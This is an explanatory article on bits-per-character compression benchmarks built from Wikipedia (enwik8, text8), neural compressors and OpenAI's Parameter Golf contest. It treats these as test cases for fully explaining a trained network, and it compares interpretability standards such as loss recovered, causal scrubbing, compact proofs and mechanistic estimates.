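# Small text-compression models and toy networks as tests of whether a trained network can be fully understood

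## Predicting text and compressing it

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. A neural network is a program made almost entirely of these numbers. Programmers choose its general form, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers until the outputs are good, so nobody writes down the method the network uses. The language models behind chatbots contain billions of these numbers, often hundreds of billions, so some researchers study far smaller networks, hoping to explain at least one completely. Some of these networks solve artificial puzzles, such as arithmetic or bracket matching. Others predict text, which is also what a large language model first learns to do. Text prediction has an unusually clear score, which comes from data compression.

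### Prediction measured in bits

A character-level model goes through a text one character at a time. Before each character it assigns a probability to everything that could come next. After "Philadelphi" a good model of English puts nearly all the probability on "a"; after "The " the probability spreads over many letters. When the true character arrives, the model's cost is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it had assigned to that character. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/4 costs two, and 1/256 costs eight. The average cost over a text of N characters is the cross-entropy, in bits per character (bpc):

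bpc = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the character at position t, and the bar means "given the characters before it". *tufazip* (He, 2026), an account of a neural compressor for Wikipedia, points out that doubling the probability of the character that actually occurs saves exactly one bit. Training software usually takes natural logarithms and reports the loss in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so a loss of 0.69 nats per character is about 1 bpc.

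A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 256 possible values of a byte scores 8 bpc. People do much better. The mathematician Claude Shannon measured this around 1950 with a guessing game. In one experiment, described in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, the subject saw the previous 100 characters of a biography of Jefferson and guessed the next one until correct. The number of guesses gives upper and lower bounds on the entropy. Mahoney's *About the Test Data* reports that the estimates from Shannon and from a later study by Cover and King run from 0.6 to 1.3 bpc for English reduced to 26 lower-case letters and the space.

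### From probabilities to a compressed file

Arithmetic coding uses a model's probabilities to turn a message into a file, representing the whole message as one number between 0 and 1. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible characters in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the piece for the character that occurred, then divides that piece in the same way for the next character. Likely characters shrink the interval less than unlikely ones. The smaller the final interval, the more digits it takes to specify a number inside it.

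Witten, Neal and Cleary (1987), in *Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression*, use an alphabet of six symbols with fixed probabilities: a 0.2, e 0.3, i 0.1, o 0.2, u 0.1 and ! 0.1. Laid end to end, these give "a" the range from 0 to 0.2, "e" the range from 0.2 to 0.5, "i" the range from 0.5 to 0.6, and so on. The first three characters of their example message are "eai":

| Character | Probability | Interval after encoding it | Cost in bits |
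|---|---|---|---|
| e | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 1.74 |
| a | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.26 | 2.32 |
| i | 0.1 | 0.23 to 0.236 | 3.32 |

The second step takes the first fifth of the interval from 0.2 to 0.5, because "a" is assigned the first fifth. The third step takes the part between five tenths and six tenths of the result. The final width is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006, and −log₂ 0.006 is 7.38, the sum of the last column. A file holds only whole bits, and eight are enough here because every binary fraction that begins 0.00111011 lies between 0.2305 and 0.2344, inside the final interval.

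The decoder repeats the same divisions. Any number in that range falls in the slice for "e", then in the part of that slice for "a", then in the part of that for "i". The decoder also needs a signal to stop. Witten and colleagues reserve "!" as an end mark, but a stored message length would also work.

When a neural network replaces the fixed table, the probabilities change at every step, but the rest of the procedure stays the same. The decoder must have the same network so that it can recompute the probabilities from the characters it has already recovered. With exact arithmetic, the overhead is at most two bits for the entire message, regardless of its length. Older schemes such as Huffman coding give each symbol a whole number of bits, which can waste up to one bit per symbol. This waste matters most when the predictor is good. For example, a character with probability 0.95 ideally needs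 about 0.07 bits, but a Huffman code for single characters uses at least one.

A model's cross-entropy on a text therefore gives, almost exactly, the size of the compressed file it would produce. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that the standard training objective for language models is already a maximum-compression objective. The file size in bytes is the bpc times the number of characters, divided by eight. At 1 bpc, a text of 100 million one-byte characters compresses to 12.5 megabytes (MB), and each 0.01 bpc corresponds to 125,000 bytes.

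This sum leaves out the size of the model, which is also needed to unpack the file. Delétang and colleagues measured compression with and without the model on a billion bytes of Wikipedia, counting two bytes for each of a model's adjustable numbers. Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion of these numbers, shrank the text to 8.9% of its original size, but the total was 1,409% with the model included. A network with 3.2 million adjustable numbers reached 17.0% without the model and 17.7% with it. A compression contest on a text of this length therefore favours small models, or models that don't have to be sent with the file.

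He's program, tufazip, takes the second route. It begins with a small pre-trained network packed into 4.33 MB, expands it to 163 million adjustable numbers, and keeps training it during compression. The decoder repeats the same training on the text it recovers, so the file doesn't need to store the values learned along the way. Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* that compressing or decompressing takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 processors. Such a model is harder to interpret than a network whose training has finished, because its numbers keep changing as it works through the text.

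### The Wikipedia files and the two contests

Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who works on data compression, made the texts from a database dump of the English Wikipedia dated 3 March 2006. The first billion bytes of the dump are called enwik9, and the first 100 million are called enwik8. Both files include the pages' markup as well as their prose. Some characters take more than one byte, so "bits per character" on these files strictly means bits per byte.

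The third file, text8, is a cleaned version. To compare compression programs with the human guessing experiments, which used only 27 symbols, Mahoney removed markup, tables and links to other languages, spelled out digits ("20" becomes "two zero"), put everything in lower case and replaced each remaining run of characters other than letters with a single space. text8 is the first 100 million bytes of the result. Cleaning shrinks enwik8 to about 74 MB, so roughly the last quarter of text8 comes from articles not in enwik8.

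Mahoney also runs the *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, a public ranking of programs by the combined size of the compressed enwik9 file and a zipped copy of the decompressor. The table also lists enwik8 results, but they do not affect the order. The benchmark offers no prize money, and its stated aim is research in artificial intelligence, on the grounds that a good compressor must distinguish a probable string such as "recognize speech" from an improbable one such as "reckon eyes peach". In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006), Mahoney argued that ideal text compression would amount to passing the Turing test.

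The Hutter Prize offers money for the same task under tighter limits. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, launched it in 2006 with enwik8 and a fund of €50,000, and in 2020 moved it to enwik9 and €500,000. Entrants must reproduce the file exactly, and the size of the program counts toward the total. The rules allow 10 gigabytes of memory, no graphics processor, and around 50 hours on one core of an ordinary laptop. A new record wins a share of the fund equal to its fractional improvement, so the minimum qualifying improvement of 1% wins €5,000. The last winning entry on enwik8, from 2017, took 15.28 MB including the program, or 1.22 bits per character.

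Winners of the prize must publish documented source code and explain the ideas behind it. Readers can learn much about how a hand-built compressor works from this material, but for a neural network it covers only the architecture and training procedure, not what the network learned to do.

### The parts of a network

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, or weights. They start at random values. Training then repeatedly takes a batch of text, calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the cross-entropy, and makes that change. The numbers that the network computes while processing a particular text are its activations, which vary with the input even after training ends and the parameters are fixed.

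A recurrent network reads in order and keeps a running summary, the hidden state, which is a list of activations. At each character it computes a new state from the old state and the character:

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

W, U and b are the parameters, and tanh maps each result to between −1 and 1. Everything the network retains about earlier text has to be stored in h. Information tends to fade in this plain form because every step mixes the whole state and applies tanh again.

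The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reduces the fading. Each of its units, called a cell, has a stored value c and three gates, which are activations between 0 and 1:

cₜ = f × cₜ₋₁ + i × g, and hₜ = o × tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old value is kept, the input gate i sets how much of a new candidate value g is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the result the rest of the network receives. The network recomputes all four at each step from the current character and the previous h. If f stays near 1 and i near 0, a cell can hold its value over hundreds of characters, so it could in principle record that the text is still inside a quotation.

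A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, processes all positions in a stretch of text together instead of keeping a running summary of this sort. At each position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which in a small model is a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The vector starts as a code for the character at that position, usually with information about where the position is. Each layer then reads the vector and adds something to it, using two kinds of component.

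Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It scores the current position's query against the key at that position and each earlier one by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the results. The head turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, averages the values using those weights, and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream at the current position. If the query at one position matches the key forty characters back, the head copies mostly from that earlier position.

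The other component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), consists of neurons and works at each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. It then multiplies its own fixed vector by the result and adds that to the stream. After the last layer, a final set of weights converts the stream into one score per character, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities.

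Because every component adds its output to a shared total, the final scores are a sum of contributions from individual heads and neurons, apart from a rescaling step that most transformers include. This makes it possible to study what one head contributed to one prediction. The bluntest method is ablation, which means removing the component, or replacing its output with an average or with its output on some other text, and measuring the loss again. If ablating a head raises the loss from 1.20 to 1.35 bpc, the compressed version of enwik8 would grow by nearly 1.9 MB. The head evidently matters, but the increase doesn't show what it computes. Ablation can also make a useful head seem unimportant if another head does the same job.

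### Why start small

Researchers can check a small network on a small task in ways that are impossible with larger networks and tasks. If a network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99, it has 10,000 possible inputs, and a researcher can run all of them and compare each output with what a proposed explanation predicts. Training takes minutes or hours, so the researcher can also repeat it from many random starting points and see whether the same mechanism appears each time. Arithmetic and bracket matching also have textbook algorithms, which the researcher can look for in the weights.

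A text model can be tested on every possible input only if the inputs are short. The alphabet of text8 allows 19,683 strings of three characters, but about 200 trillion strings of ten. There is also no textbook algorithm for predicting the next character of an encyclopedia. Still, a small text model lets researchers study a network trained on real, irregular data that takes little compute to retrain and has few enough parts to list.

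Large models may work differently from small ones, and a result from Delétang and colleagues gives some support to this worry. They fed grayscale image patches, as raw bytes, to their 3.2-million-parameter transformer, which had been trained only on enwik8. The "compressed" images came out at 216% of their original size, because the network kept giving tiny probabilities to the bytes that occurred. Llama 2, trained primarily on text, reduced the same images to 53%. The researchers attributed this to in-context learning, the ability to pick up patterns from new data without any change to the weights. Llama 2 was some two thousand times larger and had also seen vastly more varied text, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of training. Either way, even a complete account of the small network would have left out the ability that let Llama 2 compress the images.

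Has anyone fully explained a trained network of this kind, by a stricter standard than plausibility? Do the mechanisms found in these attempts also occur in large language models, and do the methods work there?

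## Choosing a model and a text to study

Networks that perform tasks with a known solution are the easiest to check but the least like a language model, so researchers have tried several compromises.

| Candidate | Parameters | Training data | Known target algorithm | Explained so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic networks | 8 to 1,408 | Short lists of numbers, with tasks such as finding the second largest | Yes | The smallest almost completely, larger ones in part |
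| Modular-arithmetic transformers | Roughly 200,000 | Sums that wrap around at a fixed number, like hours on a clock | Known answers, several possible methods | The main algorithm |
| Character-level models on enwik8 or text8 | About 500,000 to hundreds of millions | 100 million bytes of Wikipedia | No | Some single cells |
| TinyStories models | About 1 to 33 million | Simple stories written by larger language models | No | Some features and circuits |
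| One- to four-layer transformers on general text | About 1 to 13 million, often plus tens of millions for the vocabulary | Web pages, books, code | No | The main attention patterns in models without MLPs, much less of the rest |

TinyStories is an attempt to simplify the training text while keeping it in natural language. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft Research released it in 2023. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a three- or four-year-old would understand, and included a few random words in each request to vary the stories. Models with under 10 million parameters, including some with a single layer, learned to write fluent stories of several paragraphs. A full account of such a model would have to cover grammar, some plot, and patterns in the writing of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which produced the training text.

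enwik8 contains prose written by people, and programmers have spent twenty years writing programs to compress it. Their results provide reference points that TinyStories lacks. If a network scores 1.7 bits per character, a researcher can look up which hand-written methods do equally well.

### What enwik8 contains

The file is a sequence of Wikipedia pages in XML, a format that labels each item with tags. Every page has a title, an identification number, the time of its last edit and the editor's name, followed by the article itself in Wikipedia's own markup. When Mahoney cleaned enwik8 with the method used for text8, he recorded the file's size after each step, and the differences give a rough inventory:

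| Material | Size in MB |
|---|---|
| Page data outside the article text | 3.2 |
| Web addresses | 2.2 |
| Links to the same article in other languages | 2.4 |
| Hidden targets of links within Wikipedia | 2.9 |
| Templates (in double braces) | 2.0 |
| Tables | 2.5 |
| Remaining square brackets | 3.2 |
| Coded special characters | 2.7 |
| Punctuation, non-English letters and surplus spaces | 5.0 |
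| HTML tags, footnotes, redirects and other small items | 3.8 |
| Remaining letters, digits and single spaces | 70.0 |

Each article ends with closing tags for the text, the revision and the page, always in that order. A network can predict each tag from the one before it, without tracking which tags are open. Predicting them correctly is therefore weak evidence that a network represents nesting.

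Links are a better test. They open with two square brackets and close with two more, and the text between them can be long. To predict the closing pair reliably, a network must keep track of the open link across all the characters inside it. In enwik9, Mahoney counted 20,214,205 opening brackets and 20,216,224 closing ones, each about three times as common as the word "the".

Other parts of the file are nearly random. A timestamp such as 2002-09-22T16:02:58Z has 20 characters, and its dashes, colons and letters are always in the same positions. About 160 million seconds passed between Wikipedia's launch in January 2001 and the dump. If edit times were spread evenly over that period, even the best model would need about 27 bits for each timestamp, or nearly 1.4 bpc. Real edits cluster towards the end of the period, which lowers that number somewhat.

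Letters outside the basic English alphabet take two or more bytes each. Most Greek letters begin with one of the same two bytes, so every other byte inside a Greek word is easy to predict. A byte-level network can learn this pattern without learning any Greek.

Mahoney also plotted how far back each string last appeared. In enwik8, two-byte strings typically recur after 10 to 300 bytes and four-byte strings after 1,000 to 10,000. Eight-byte strings most often recur after 100,000 bytes or more. A transformer that reads 1,000 characters at a time cannot copy most of these longer repeats from its input, so it must store the useful ones in its weights.

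Researchers who want to avoid markup can use text8, which has 27 symbols. In Mahoney's tests, compressed text8 was about 6% smaller than compressed enwik8 with ppmd, a program that counts short strings, and only 1% smaller with the stronger paq8h. The predictable tags in enwik8 seem to roughly offset its unpredictable numbers, names and addresses. For interpretability, markup has one advantage over prose, because a researcher can state exactly the rule for closing a link and check whether a network follows it.

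### From eight bits to just over one

Compression programs show how much each kind of information helps compression, because their programmers chose what information each program could use. The simpler programs in the next table count how often each byte has followed a given context, meaning the bytes just before it. The table gives the compressed size of enwik8, excluding the size of the program. The neural network figures come from Fabrice Bellard, who wrote the neural compressor NNCP, and from Mahoney's benchmark, which is also the source of most of the other figures.

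| Program | What it uses | Size in MB | bpc |
|---|---|---|---|
| fpaq0 | Byte frequencies | 63.39 | 5.07 |
| runcoder1 | The previous byte | 46.88 | 3.75 |
| urban | The previous two bytes | 38.22 | 3.06 |
| gzip | Repeats within the last 32 kilobytes | 36.45 | 2.92 |
| bzip2 | Sorted blocks of 900 kilobytes | 29.01 | 2.32 |
| xz | Repeats anywhere earlier in the file | 24.70 | 1.98 |
| ppmd | Up to ten previous bytes | 21.39 | 1.71 |
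| Small LSTM | 542,000 parameters and a word list | 20.50 | 1.64 |
| Large LSTM | 151 million parameters | 16.92 | 1.35 |
| NNCP v2, base | 56 million parameters | 15.60 | 1.25 |
| NNCP v3.2 | A transformer of about 200 million parameters | 14.92 | 1.19 |
| cmix v21 | Many hand-written models and an LSTM | 14.62 | 1.17 |

Only 206 of the 256 byte values occur in enwik9, and a model that learned nothing else would score 7.69 bpc. Learning how common each byte is brings the score on enwik8 to about 5.1. Using the previous byte to predict the next one saves another 1.3 bits, and using the byte before that saves another 0.7. ppmd looks up to ten bytes back and falls back on a shorter string when it has not seen the longer one. This gets it to 1.71 bpc, so counts of short strings account for 6.3 of the 8 bits in each byte. These counts are enough to predict most spelling, common phrases and the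 fixed parts of the XML.

Any gain from using longer context, such as an article's topic or a name from an earlier paragraph, must be part of the half a bit per character that separates ppmd from cmix, or of what cmix still fails to predict. Averaging makes these abilities look minor. A network that saves five bits on one character in a hundred improves its score by only 0.05 bpc, even though it may need complex mechanisms to do so.

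Nobody has worked out how much each kind of regularity contributes to that last half bit. In *The Hutter Prize*, a talk on the contest, Fraser (2026) says "We don't know how winning systems are really winning" and asks whether they learn syntax, semantics or just formatting. At higher losses, we can tell what a model must have learned by comparing it with simple programs that score the same, but below about 1.7 bpc, two networks with the same score could rely on quite different regularities.

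### Compressors that learn as they go

In March 2026 NNCP led Mahoney's ranking on enwik9 with 107.3 MB, including the decompressor, and cmix was second with 108.2 MB. The compressor tufazip, by He, beat both with 105.39 MB but ranked only second when He submitted it on 7 September. Downing reports that by 21 November a dozen compressors could beat tufazip's score, all of them hybrids that combine neural networks with other methods.

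The Hutter Prize, with its tighter limits on time and memory, has a separate record. In April 2026 the contest's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, listed a 2024 program by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll at 110.8 MB and a threshold of less than 109.7 MB for the next winner. One of the later entries, *cmix-obias*, builds on that program and adds an LSTM with 256 cells and 23,002 bytes of pretrained weights.

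NNCP, like tufazip, keeps training its network as it compresses, which makes it an awkward subject for interpretability. *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* (Bellard, 2019) describes an NNCP network that starts untrained, while tufazip's starts pre-trained. *NNCP v2* (Bellard, 2021) reports that the second version also retrains on the past 10 million symbols every 500,000 symbols.

A researcher could save the network at the end of a run, but most of the score came from earlier versions of it. The score is an average over the whole file, including the beginning, when the network had learned almost nothing. Conventional language-model results on enwik8 come from a finished network and cover only the last 5 MB, which is held out of training. Bellard warns against comparing the two kinds of figure. For the larger NNCP models, a preprocessor also replaces frequent strings with symbols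 from a set of about 16,000, so part of the spelling never reaches the network.

cmix is harder still to treat as one network. Knoll's program runs many hand-written models side by side, and small neural networks learn how much weight to give each prediction. It uses about 31 gigabytes of memory, much of it for statistics collected along the way, and takes about a week to compress enwik9. Its relatives in the prize contest also contain a good deal of human knowledge. *fx2-cmix*, the 2024 winner, has hand-written language processing, a special transformation for Wikipedia's format and a list that puts similar articles next to each other. An account of its neural parts alone would omit much of what makes it compress well.

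Other compressors do use a network that has already been trained. *ts_zip* uses a language model with 169 million parameters, trained mostly on English text, and shrinks enwik8 to 13.8 MB, or 1.11 bpc. Tacconelli (2026), in *Nacrith*, reaches 0.94 bpc with the help of a 135-million-parameter model. Neither figure includes the size of the model. Models trained on large text collections have often seen Wikipedia, which could make these results better than they would be on unfamiliar text. To check for memorisation, Tacconelli also compressed a document published after the model's training data ended, and got 0.72 bpc.

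### Weights against text

At two bytes each, a million parameters occupy 2 MB, or 0.16 bpc over enwik8. The base version of NNCP v2 has 56 million parameters and would need 112 MB, which is more than the uncompressed file and seven times the compressed text. The large version has 187 million parameters and would need 374 MB. It saves 0.58 MB of compressed text over the base version but adds 262 MB of weights.

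Bellard's small LSTM is the only neural network in the table whose weights it would be reasonable to send with the compressed text. Its 542,000 parameters would take 1.1 MB and the text 20.5 MB, for a total of about 21.6 MB, or 1.73 bpc. This is only a rough estimate, because the 20.5 MB figure comes from a network that was still learning.

Conventional enwik8 models are large too. Transformer-XL, a 2019 design from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, scored 1.06 bpc on the held-out text with 41 million parameters and 0.99 with 277 million. At two bytes per parameter, even the smaller version takes 82 MB, nearly as much as the text it trained on. A network of that size has room to memorise long passages, so anyone explaining it would have to separate memorised text from general rules.

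In 2025 a smaller project, a character-level version of nanoGPT (a short open-source program for training transformers), reached 1.43 bpc on enwik8, and 1.36 with a deeper network. These scores are well short of the best, but the models are ordinary transformers with fixed weights, which makes them more practical to study than NNCP.

### Parameter Golf

From 18 March to 30 April 2026, according to the official terms, OpenAI ran a contest that limited the size of the network. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes the task, which was to train a language model in ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 processors and fit its weights and training code into 16 MB. The score was the loss, in bits per byte, on held-out pages from FineWeb, a collection of cleaned web text. More than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 entries, and most of them mentioned using AI coding agents.

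OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244. The winning entry scored 1.0565, according to CodeSOTA, which reproduces the official leaderboard. In a separate track for unusual designs, the best entry reached 1.12. These scores can't be compared directly with enwik8 scores, because web prose has little markup and the entrants' models read word pieces instead of characters. Each entry had to include a complete set of trained weights, small enough to download in seconds.

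Many entries used quantisation, which rounds each weight so that it takes fewer bits. At six bits per weight, 16 MB holds about 21 million weights, before any further compression. Rounding need not make a network harder to study, and could make it easier. One entry had 73.7 million weights, nearly all limited to −1, 0 and 1, and scored 1.157. Each such weight adds a signal, subtracts it or ignores it, but there are more weights to explain. In the strongest entries, the rounded weights come with small correction matrices, which a researcher has to add back before analysing the network.

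Another trick, reusing layers, makes a model even harder to understand. *Parameter Golf*, a detailed history of the contest, reports that the final design had 11 layers but ran layers three to five three times, for 17 steps in all. The same weights therefore process three different kinds of input, each from a different stage of the computation. An explanation of a neuron in layer four would have to hold on all three passes, or include how the neuron's role changes between them.

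Test-time training raises the same difficulty as NNCP. The model is scored on its predictions for a chunk of text, then trains on that chunk before moving to the next. The winning design trained small add-on matrices separately for each document and also updated the main weights between batches of documents. Its score therefore belongs to a long series of slightly different networks. The winner also kept a running count of word-piece sequences and used it to adjust the network's predictions.

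A researcher can avoid most of this by choosing an entry without test-time training, which compresses only slightly worse. One such entry scored 1.0856 bits per byte. A later entry on the same base added test-time training, together with one other change, and scored 1.0828. An even plainer entry, from 1 April, removed test-time training and several other additions in favour of a larger model, and took the lead at the time with 1.0979. It would make a better subject than the winner because it is one fixed network, and its score is only about 0.04 bits per byte worse.

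Some apparent breakthroughs in the contest were errors, and similar errors could mislead someone who uses loss to judge an explanation. Several entries reported scores between 0.8 and 1.0 by blending the network with an older compression method. These scores were invalid because the blending formula gave the possible next symbols probabilities that summed to more than 1. On the last day, other entries beat the leader because a faulty script had put 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents into the training data.

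### What a small enwik8 network might contain

No one has published a full account of a network of any size trained on enwik8. Published analyses of character-level models cover only individual cells or particular behaviours. The obvious way to improve on these analyses is to pick the smallest network that still predicts the text reasonably well.

Mahoney's programs p5 and p6, written in 2000, are an extreme example. They are neural networks with no hidden layer. Each input stands for a context, such as the last three characters, and connects directly to a single output that predicts the next bit. p6 has about 4 million inputs, uses contexts of up to five bytes and compresses enwik8 to 2.03 bpc. Knowing its design is almost enough to understand it, since each weight measures how strongly one context favours a 1 over a 0. However, p6 uses a hash function to assign contexts to inputs, so unrelated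 contexts can share a weight.

Bellard's small LSTM is a more interesting target. It has three layers of 90 cells, few enough to list, and at 1.64 bpc it does slightly better than ppmd. ppmd predicts from counts of short strings and had 256 MB of memory to store them, while the LSTM's parameters would fit in about 1 MB. The LSTM therefore cannot be storing the same table, and must use a more compact method to make predictions of similar quality. Some of the saving comes from a preprocessor outside the network, which replaces about 45,000 common words with codes of one to three bytes. A version trained on raw bytes would show how well the network predicts without the preprocessor.

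## Deciding what counts as full understanding

Anyone explaining a network such as Bellard's small LSTM needs a way to tell when the explanation is complete, but interpretability researchers have not agreed on one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that they share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description" and still rely more on human judgement than on mathematical principles. They have proposed at least five standards, but each can let an incomplete explanation pass if applied loosely. Many papers report the fraction of loss recovered, which is an even looser measure.

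### The fraction of loss recovered

To calculate this score, a researcher replaces part of a network with whatever the explanation predicts for that part, then measures the loss. The scale runs from a baseline, usually the loss with the part removed, to the loss of the intact network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses the usual formula:

fraction recovered = 1 − (explanation's loss − network's loss) / (baseline loss − network's loss)

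In a hypothetical example, a network scores 1.2 bpc on enwik8, the explanation scores 1.5, and the baseline is 5.1 (about what byte frequencies alone achieve). The explanation recovers 1 − 0.3/3.9, or 92%, of the network's improvement over the baseline. But the missing 0.3 bpc adds 3.75 MB to the compressed file, slightly more than the difference between Bellard's small LSTM and his large one, which has nearly 280 times as many parameters.

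The score looks good because the first few bits are easy to save. ppmd only counts short strings and has nothing to do with the network, yet it would recover 87% at its 1.71 bpc. A worse baseline also raises the score. The same explanation recovers 96% when measured against the 8 bpc of uniform guessing.

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe this problem in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express each of a model's activations using a few features, or properties of the input. Their designs recovered more of the loss, but the researchers could not say what the remaining error meant or how small it had to be. Reporting that error in bits per character, next to the scores of simple programs, would at least show its size.

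### Rebuilding the network by hand

Under one standard, the researcher must write a working network, or an ordinary program, from the explanation alone, without copying the trained weights. A vague explanation such as "these cells help with links" fails this test because it doesn't specify which weights to write.

The weakness is that a hand-built network can do the same job in a different way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI safety, ran into this problem with a network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) describes a hand-built version that is more accurate than the trained one, although the researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to anything in it. The problem is worse for text. cmix compresses enwik8 far better than the small LSTM, but we learn nothing from cmix's hand-written parts about what the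 LSTM's 270 cells do. A fairer test would require the hand-built version to make the same mistakes as the trained network.

### Predicting the effect of ablations

An explanation that assigns jobs to components implies what should happen when a researcher changes them. If a cell records only whether a link is open, then replacing its value inside one link with its value inside a link from another text should leave the network's predictions unchanged. Replacing it with a value from outside a link should make the network less likely to predict closing brackets. Causal scrubbing makes such swaps throughout a network, exchanging all the activations that the explanation treats as equivalent.

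The values used to replace a component's output affect how hard the test is. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI prefers averages over all the training text to averages over examples of the task under study. If every example contains an open link, a component's average on those examples still indicates that a link is open. Substituting that average removes very little information, so the component looks unnecessary.

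An explanation can also pass the test by including too much. A circuit (a set of components said to carry out a computation) that contains the whole network will still work when everything outside it is removed, so the circuit's size has to count too. Some researchers make the test harder by searching for the values that do the most damage when substituted for those of the removed components. A mathematical proof is stricter still, because it has to cover every possible value.

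### Proving a bound with a short proof

Running a network on every possible input proves exactly how accurate it is, without any insight into how it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) reasoned that someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly as much with less work. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it, and its tightness by comparing the guaranteed accuracy with the true accuracy.

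Their test case was a transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention head, no MLP, 8,320 parameters and about 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and the networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. They also checked their method on 604 more networks that read lists of various lengths.

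All the networks worked in much the same way. The head's attention to a number grows about 3.4-fold with each step up in size, so 41 gets 3.4 times the attention that 40 does. The largest number dominates the weighted average, and the head copies it to the output. The researchers turned this account into 102 proof strategies, including these:

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
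|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also the steady growth of attention with size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simplified matrices for attention and the direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |

The 34-million-operation proof relies on the head taking a weighted average. If the network answers correctly on lists made up of the largest number, the last number and copies of any one other number, it must also be correct on lists that mix those other numbers. The proof therefore needs to cover only combinations of three numbers instead of four. It also saves work by reusing intermediate results.

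The shorter proofs avoid going through all the combinations of three by finding the worst case for each part of the calculation separately. This can go wrong when two parts depend on the same number, because the worst case for one part may require that number to be 10 while the worst case for the other requires it to be 50, which is impossible for any real input. Gross and colleagues knew from their analysis which parts barely varied with which numbers, and used this to reduce the conflict. The correction doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

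More accurate explanations also gave tighter bounds. One simplification assumes that attention depends only on a number's size. This assumption is more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others, and the bounds tended to be tighter where it was more accurate.

The main obstacle was leftover error with no visible pattern. Ten errors of 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof must allow for a total of 1 if the signs are unknown. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the maximum possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed essentially nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

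A researcher can make any explanation look good by reporting only the length of the proof or only the tightness of its bound. Brute force gives a perfect bound, and proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Researchers have not agreed on how short and tight a proof must be to count as full understanding. The method works better for comparing explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it as a way to grade the accuracy and simplicity of explanations from any source.

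Later work supports the link between understanding and tightness, but has not brought useful proofs for language models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* cites a 2025 result on networks trained on group operations, which generalise clock arithmetic: a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. It then tries to remove the need to write each proof by hand. The starting point is a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers at once with a single list of features. The proof carries an error bound from layer to layer:

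error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from that layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 3 in each of four layers, the proven error bound would be 81 times the initial error, even if the real network shrank that error. For a TinyStories model with 33 million parameters, the bound on the whole network was vacuous, meaning it guaranteed nothing, but bounds on individual MLP layers were not.

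Part of the new error arises when several features feed into the same neuron. Penalising this while training the crosscoder raised the leading feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but the crosscoder's reconstruction error rose by about 20%.

### Estimating accuracy from the weights

ARC supported the work on compact proofs but doubts that proofs can ever cover large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) objects that proving an absence of structure is extremely hard. Everyone expects a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, because no pattern suggests otherwise, but nobody has proved it. ARC proposes to reason about networks in the same way, by assuming there is no further structure until someone points it out and giving a best estimate instead of a guarantee. For the largest-of-four network, this approach came much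 closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

A mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy or loss is deduced from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a network whose average output should be 0 according to a rough analysis, but which outputs 1 on all 100 test inputs. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate counts those 100 outputs but keeps the estimated average for all other inputs at 0, because nothing in the analysis connects them to the tested ones. To move the estimate to 1, someone would have to find in the weights why the network outputs 1.

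The standard is that a mechanistic estimate should be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. The expected squared error of sampling is the variance of the output divided by the number of runs. For a network that is right 95% of the time, 10,000 runs typically give an error of about 0.2 percentage points, so a mechanistic estimate that uses the same computation should be at least that close. ARC conjectures that this is possible for every network, given an explanation roughly no longer than the weights. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

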